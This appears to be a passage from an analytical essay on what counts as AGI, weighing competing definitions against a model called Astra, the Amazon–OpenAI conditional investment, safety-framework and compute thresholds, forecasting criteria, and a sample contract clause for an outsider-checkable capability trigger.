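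Much of the evidence Aguilera Briones used is now out of date. The last column of this table updates the verdicts with results for Astra and later models.

| Definition based on | Verdict on 2024–2025 systems | Verdict on Astra and newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | AGI | AGI, more clearly |
| Economic value | Undecided | Still undecided |
| Levels of capability | Not AGI | Undecided without scores on most cognitive tasks |
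| Human mental tests | Not AGI | Probably not AGI, because of long-term memory |
| Efficiency of learning | Not AGI | Disputed |

The verdict on learning efficiency has changed the most, because Astra and several newer models have come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. That may not be enough to show that they learn efficiently. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Astra learns a new game in fewer moves than most people, but it has had far more preparation than any person. Chollet's formula counts that reading as prior knowledge, which lowers the score.

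On memory, Brockman told Stratechery that models had gone surprisingly far by writing things down, and that it doesn't matter how a system stores what it learns. *A Definition of AGI* treats such notes as a workaround. Huxiu identifies a problem even if notes count as memory, because the notation Astra invented for the ARC-AGI-3 games did not carry over from one task to the next. A system that forgets what it learned after each task would be hard to call human-level.

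Whether Astra meets an economic definition of AGI is undecided because the best results come from digital tasks, often with no human score for comparison. In Hong's trial at Epoch AI, neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 met the standard for employees. Reliability is also a problem. Huxiu reports that the length of task Astra can complete on its own falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. METR's newer test includes longer tasks, and reports based on it suggest that 12 hours is too low, but a drop of about tenfold would still matter to an employer.

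Huxiu also describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved employees' leave requests too readily, and the shop lost $62,000 in four months. The case is useful evidence about how well an AI can run a business, but it is hardly evidence about Astra, which had been out for a week when Huxiu's article appeared.

The choice of definition matters most for systems like Astra, which meet some of the five definitions and not others. A more capable system that met all five would leave little to dispute in practice, though it wouldn't show which definition is right.

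### The case that AGI is here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years before Astra. He told Musser that generality and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely write. In his view, predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a model trained to do it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig made a similar argument in 2023.

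This view fits the literal meaning of "general" and explains why language models felt so different from chess programs. But it would have made a poor contract trigger, because Microsoft could have lost its rights to OpenAI's new technology before ChatGPT existed.

The more common argument is that Astra does enough to count as AGI. Forrester complains that independent critics keep pushing the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. Aguilera Briones makes the stronger argument that if a system produces expert work across a wide range of paid occupations, insisting on some further quality looks like metaphysics. A customer would probably agree, but Hong's trial casts doubt on whether Astra produces expert work across such a range.

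### The case that AGI is not here

Marcus thinks the key question is how robust Astra's abilities are. He suspects that Astra does best where a computer can check the answers, and notes that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, got to try it before the launch. Months of independent use would show whether he is right about how far its abilities extend.

Ben Goertzel, another early advocate of AGI research, has used Astra and told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Whether this counts against Astra depends on the definition of AGI. Under the Charter, his experience would partly count in Astra's favour, because doing an expert's work faster is one way to outperform humans. But his remark that he could do everything Astra does leaves open how much of his own work Astra can do.

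Creativity is also the main gap for people who think AGI must be able to invent. Bauschard describes a test suggested by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in which researchers train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This is a good test of originality but a very demanding standard for human-level ability, since only one person made that discovery.

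Bauschard concludes that Astra is "proto-AGI". He thinks the evidence shows a major advance in computer use and rapid learning, but not that Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

### The case for dropping the word

Hanna and Bender reject the whole question. They argue that talk of AGI makes a program that is good at one thing, such as predicting words, look capable of fixing social services or climate change, and that it helps companies attract investment and public money while avoiding accountability. They suggest asking anyone who promises AGI or warns of it which social or political problems they want to hide.

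Their June 2025 description of what AI can do is too narrow for a model that operates software and checks proofs. Their criticism of the term "AGI" holds up better. Brockman and Huang made their claims without defining it, and Altman himself calls the term marketing, though he benefits from the excitement. The label does not help a buyer determine whether Astra can do payroll.

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation commits the company to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. That commitment would be much harder to enforce if everyone agreed that the term AGI meant nothing, and OpenAI would benefit most. Critics who want to hold the company to its mission therefore have a reason to keep the term and insist on a definition.

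### Which disagreements are about facts

Suppose both sides had a complete record of everything Astra can and can't do. Any disagreement that survived would be about what AGI means.

| Question | Fact or meaning? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can Astra do open-ended work reliably? | Fact | Months of work for many employers |
| Can it use what it learned on one job in the next? | Fact | Related tasks spread over several weeks |
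| Do saved notes count as memory? | Meaning | A decision about what the test is for |
| Does a vast amount of training count against it? | Meaning | A choice between skill and efficient learning |
| Must AGI be able to invent? | Meaning | A choice of reference class, since few people invent anything |
| Does the internal model's proof count? | Meaning | A claim that names one system |

Marcus and Brockman disagree at least partly about facts, so better evidence could narrow their disagreement. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree about everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because Agüera y Arcas cares about the range of tasks a system can attempt and Bach cares about how efficiently it learns.

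Huxiu argues that the dispute proves AGI has not arrived, because nobody would still be arguing if a system had crossed the threshold. That would be reasonable if everyone used the same threshold, but people use different ones, so the argument could continue long after a system had met most of the definitions.

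## Writing a threshold that an outsider can check

People who write contracts can leave out the term AGI and name something that outsiders can measure, so they don't have to wait for everyone to agree on what AGI means. Insurers faced a similar choice with catastrophe bonds, which pass the cost of a rare disaster to investors. The investors earn interest on the money they put up, but they lose some or all of that money if the disaster happens.

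Early bonds had opaque terms. Reuters describes a five-year legal fight between a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) and its bondholders over what a bond covered after a 2008 hurricane. It reports that issuers have since moved towards triggers that are easier to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Anyone can look up a wind reading, but total insurance losses take a long time to add up and depend on which claims the insurers accept.

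### What a measured trigger misses

A bond that pays according to wind speed may not match the insurer's losses. Suppose it pays $100 million if the gauge at a city's airport records 200 kilometres an hour. A storm that strikes the suburbs could cost the insurer $300 million while the gauge reads only 160, and the bond would pay nothing. Another storm could hit the airport and little else, and the insurer would collect $100 million against $10 million of claims. Insurance specialists call this mismatch basis risk. Some bonds still pay according to the insurer's actual losses, because some insurers prefer the risk of a dispute to basis risk.

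Drug-company mergers with payments that depend on regulatory approval have the same weakness. Celgene's former shareholders lost the entire payment because one approval came 36 days late, although that delay can hardly have changed the drug's value.

For two companies, basis risk often costs less than litigation. When the wrong storm triggers a bond, money moves from the investors to the insurer, and both sides can price in that possibility. Both lose the money they spend on five years of litigation. The comparison changes when a trigger protects people who didn't sign the contract, because nobody compensates the public if a dangerous system happens not to reach the threshold for a safety duty. A commercial clause can therefore rely on a cruder measurement than a charter or a law can.

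### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI by the end of March, a deadline anyone could observe. Its announcement said it would invest a further $35 billion "when certain conditions are met", but only the two companies knew what those conditions were.

The terms of the larger payment are in a letter attached to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator. Amazon had to buy all the remaining shares if OpenAI went public or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. The letter gives the amount, $34,999,999,447.98, but Amazon replaced the definition of the event with asterisks.

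Much of the rest is precise. OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of the event, and Amazon then had five business days to buy the shares. If OpenAI sent the notice late, Amazon got one extra day for each day of delay but still had to pay. Either company could ask a Delaware court to order the other to perform, and both gave up the right to a jury. If Amazon had not invested the full amount by December 31, 2028, the obligation would end. The published text does not require anyone outside the two companies to confirm the event, although the redacted definition might.

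The claim that the secret milestone was AGI came from the press. Two days before the filing, *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* (Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes, The Information) reported that the money could depend on AGI or a public offering. The companies were then still negotiating, according to Sharma's *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*, and Reuters could not verify the report. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) says the Financial Times also identified the milestone as AGI. The filing is consistent with these reports but doesn't confirm them.

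Altman appeared to deny that Amazon's deal had an AGI clause when he told CNBC on the day of the announcement, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire read the remark that way, but it doesn't quite rule one out. Microsoft's exclusive rights were due to stop at AGI, whereas Amazon's payment would have started then. Altman also called AGI a "near-term thing", and a company that expects AGI soon has good reason to avoid contracts that end when it arrives and to welcome ones that pay out.

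Amazon finished paying that summer. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, which cites Amazon's July 31 filing, Amazon paid $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second, and the last $21.3 billion after June 30. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon didn't explain why it had paid. Someone who knew only that the money was due if OpenAI went public or built AGI might have concluded that OpenAI had built AGI.

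A simpler explanation is possible, because the letter also let Amazon buy any of the shares whenever it chose. The Financial Times reported on August 1 that OpenAI had met neither condition, according to 张's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their cloud contract in April. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action over the Amazon partnership.

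The size of the instalments supports this account. A Mandatory Funding Event would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares together, but Amazon bought $13.7 billion worth and left the rest until after June, apparently by choice. This isn't conclusive, since the letter allowed a partial purchase if the law temporarily prevented a full one, but it is enough to conclude that the payment is not evidence of AGI.

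A secret definition can work for the two companies because both know its terms. It is much less useful to Amazon's shareholders, who could not have estimated when $35 billion might fall due.

### Thresholds for particular abilities

AI developers have had to write thresholds for their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which precautions they will take as their models become more capable. Most of these thresholds concern particular abilities. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

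An outsider could test this with a controlled trial. Evaluators would give one group of novices the model and another group ordinary reference material, set both groups the same harmless laboratory tasks, and compare the results. The threshold also suits the precautions it triggers, which are meant to prevent that kind of misuse. It would make little sense in a commercial licence, because a model's usefulness to someone planning a poisoning is almost no evidence of its commercial value.

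Thresholds for automated research come closer to what many people expect of AGI. One of OpenAI's tests for its highest level of self-improvement is whether AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic has assessed whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's research. Outsiders would find these numerical thresholds hard to check because the companies hold the records. The thresholds also require a comparison with how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. METR's estimate for one of Anthropic's indicators was so close to a doubling that a slightly different method could have changed the conclusion.

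A developer can rewrite its framework too. If the parties to a contract want to use a threshold from a framework, they should attach a dated copy and agree that later revisions apply only if both parties sign them.

### Counting the computing power

Lawmakers have also used the amount of computation that goes into training a model. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite California's Senate Bill 53, under which a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would use about

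6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶

operations, just over the line. A developer can do this sum before training starts, long before anyone could run a test of ability. Outsiders often have to estimate the inputs. Schwab and colleagues relied on published third-party estimates when they placed the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere below California's threshold.

Training compute measures the resources used to train a model, so it can miss large changes in what the model can do. When AISI gave the best models larger token budgets, for instance, their time horizon on cybersecurity tasks became several times longer with no extra training. Better training methods cause a similar problem. If they halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, well below a threshold set at 10²⁶.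 Compute is a good way to decide which developers should have to test their models, but it is a poor substitute for the tests.

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. That wording is nearly as open to interpretation as the Charter's. Schwab and colleagues mapped rules in 20 jurisdictions without a leading AI developer and found that three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI at all. Prohibitions concerned what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Misuse is easier to observe than ability, but a prohibition on misuse can't be enforced until somebody has misused the system.

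### Questions written for forecasters

Forecasters need clear criteria because somebody eventually has to score their predictions. One of the best-known AGI questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks when a single system will be able to do all of the following:

- pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it
- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware
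- average at least 90% on a broad set of academic questions, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems

Nobody needs a theory of intelligence to apply these criteria. But a system has to meet all four, so the hardest one determines the date. If language models master the programming, the questions and the conversation years before robots can build the car, the date will depend on progress in robotics, even though the question is about general intelligence.

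Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, which shows how quickly a criterion can become outdated. It refers to passing the kind of imitation game that would earn a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, but that contest had stopped running by 2020, so whoever resolves the question has to judge whether some other test is equivalent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 definition is closer to the Charter. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Requiring "every" occupation avoids disputes over what counts as "most", but it also means a single bad result is enough to fail a system. Suppose there are 400 such occupations and a system that meets the standard has an independent 99% chance of passing the test for each. It would pass all of them only about 2% of the time.

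These problems are tolerable on a forecasting site, where people lose only leaderboard points if a question is resolved wrongly. If billions of dollars depended on the answer, the losing side would dispute every judgement the criteria left open.

### A sample clause

The clause below is for a licence like Microsoft's that gives the licensee exclusive rights until the developer's technology reaches a threshold. The clause doesn't use the word AGI.

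1. Definition. A Qualifying System is one version of one AI model that does better work than professionals on more than half of the Listed Work. The Listed Work is the computer-based work of the occupations in Schedule A, which divides them into ten groups with equal total pay in 2025.
2. Tasks. For each test, the panel collects recent, unpublished work from people in these occupations who have no ties to either party. It draws 200 tasks at random from each group. A quarter of them must be projects that take a professional about a week.
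3. Baseline. For each task, the panel picks at random a professional with at least five years' experience and pays the normal rate. The professional may use any tool that was on sale when the parties signed this agreement.
4. Harness. Before the test, the Developer names one harness and one set of settings. The panel runs the system once on each task, without human help, and spends no more than the professional's fee.
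5. Pass mark. Three specialists compare the two pieces of work without knowing who produced them. A tie counts against the system. The system passes if it wins at least 52% of all tasks and at least 25% in every group.
6. Panel. Each party appoints one member, and those two choose a third. If anyone is more than 20 business days late, the American Arbitration Association makes the appointment. No member may have a financial interest in either party or its competitors.
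7. Timing. Either party may request a test, but not within 12 months of the last one. The panel reports within 120 days. Its findings of fact are final, and the Delaware Court of Chancery settles any dispute about what this clause means.
8. Access. If a party withholds the system or obstructs the test, the panel finds against that party.
9. Consequence and backstop. The Licensee's exclusive rights end 30 days after the panel reports a pass, and in any case on December 31, 2033.

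The pass mark is 52% instead of 50% to allow for sampling error across the 2,000 tasks. Equal pay in each group keeps the arithmetic simple, since every group counts for a tenth of the score. The tool rule lets professionals keep the software they had at signing but bars them from using the system they are competing against.

Such a test would be affordable. If the shorter tasks take seven hours each and the projects take 40, the professionals would work about 30,500 hours, costing roughly $3 million at $100 an hour. Collecting the tasks and grading the results might double or triple that. The test would still cost less than one day of the exclusive rights, if those rights are worth $10 billion a year.

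The clause also has basis risk. It leaves out physical work, and it covers tasks and week-long projects but not whole jobs, so a system could pass without being able to hold any job for a year. The parties would accept that gap in exchange for an assessment that a panel could finish in four months.

### Trying the clause on difficult cases

A difficult case for the pass mark is a system that is far better than professionals at some work and far worse at other work. The table shows the share of tasks on which each of three hypothetical systems beats professionals.

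| System | Six groups | Two groups | Two groups | Overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% | Passes |
| Jagged | 75% | 40% | 10% | 55% | Fails |
| Jagged, after improvement | 75% | 40% | 30% | 59% | Passes |

The jagged system has a higher overall score than the even one, but it fails because of the 25% minimum. The developer could object that "more than half of the work" doesn't imply any minimum, which would be a reasonable objection in a purely commercial deal. The licensee could reply that it gave up its rights in exchange for a general system. A 25% minimum is a compromise because it excludes systems that are nearly useless in some occupations but doesn't require a system to be the better worker in all of them.

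The draft also allows uneven performance between short and long tasks. A system that beat professionals on 70% of the shorter tasks and none of the week-long projects would score 52.5% overall (0.75 × 70%) and pass, provided it won enough in each group. The parties should apply the 25% minimum to the week-long projects as well.

Section 8 counts a refusal to grant access against the developer. A developer that asks for a test and then withholds the system fails the test. In a different contract, a pass might impose safety duties on the developer and so give it a reason to refuse access. Under the same rule, the panel would treat that refusal as a pass.

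But the panel can only penalise a refusal it knows about, so a developer could avoid the penalty by keeping its best model secret and submitting a weaker one. The letter agreement between OpenAI and Amazon required OpenAI's chief executive or finance chief to certify before each purchase that the company had kept its promises, and the agreement's limit on damages did not apply to intentional fraud. The sample clause could similarly require a senior officer to certify which of the developer's models is the most capable. If a government order forbids access, the developer is not at fault, so the clause should also pause the 120 days until the order ends.

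A test can become obsolete because models have been exposed to the answers or because it has become too easy for them. The clause largely avoids the first problem by collecting new tasks each time. Easy tasks do no harm here, because the pass mark is only just above half. The more serious risk is that the work disappears. By 2031 there might be few professional translators left for the panel to hire, and those who remained might have forgotten how to work with the tools of 2026. A bond that depends on a wind gauge has a similar weakness if the storm destroys the gauge, so a careful drafter names a second one. The clause could likewise list reserve occupations in Schedule A, with a rule for when the panel may use them.

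If the reserves fail too, the backstop date limits the damage. Suppose the exclusive rights are worth $2 billion a year. A wrong result at the end of 2030 could cost the developer at most $6 billion, and one at the end of 2032 at most $2 billion. The parties also have to decide which of them benefits when the date arrives. In the agreement between OpenAI and Amazon, Amazon would no longer have had to pay after that date, while in the sample clause the developer gets what a pass would have given it. Microsoft's 2025 terms similarly ended some of its rights in 2030 and 2032. A licensee that accepts such a date should ask for a lower price or a later year, because it will lose its exclusivity even if the developer never builds anything that could pass.
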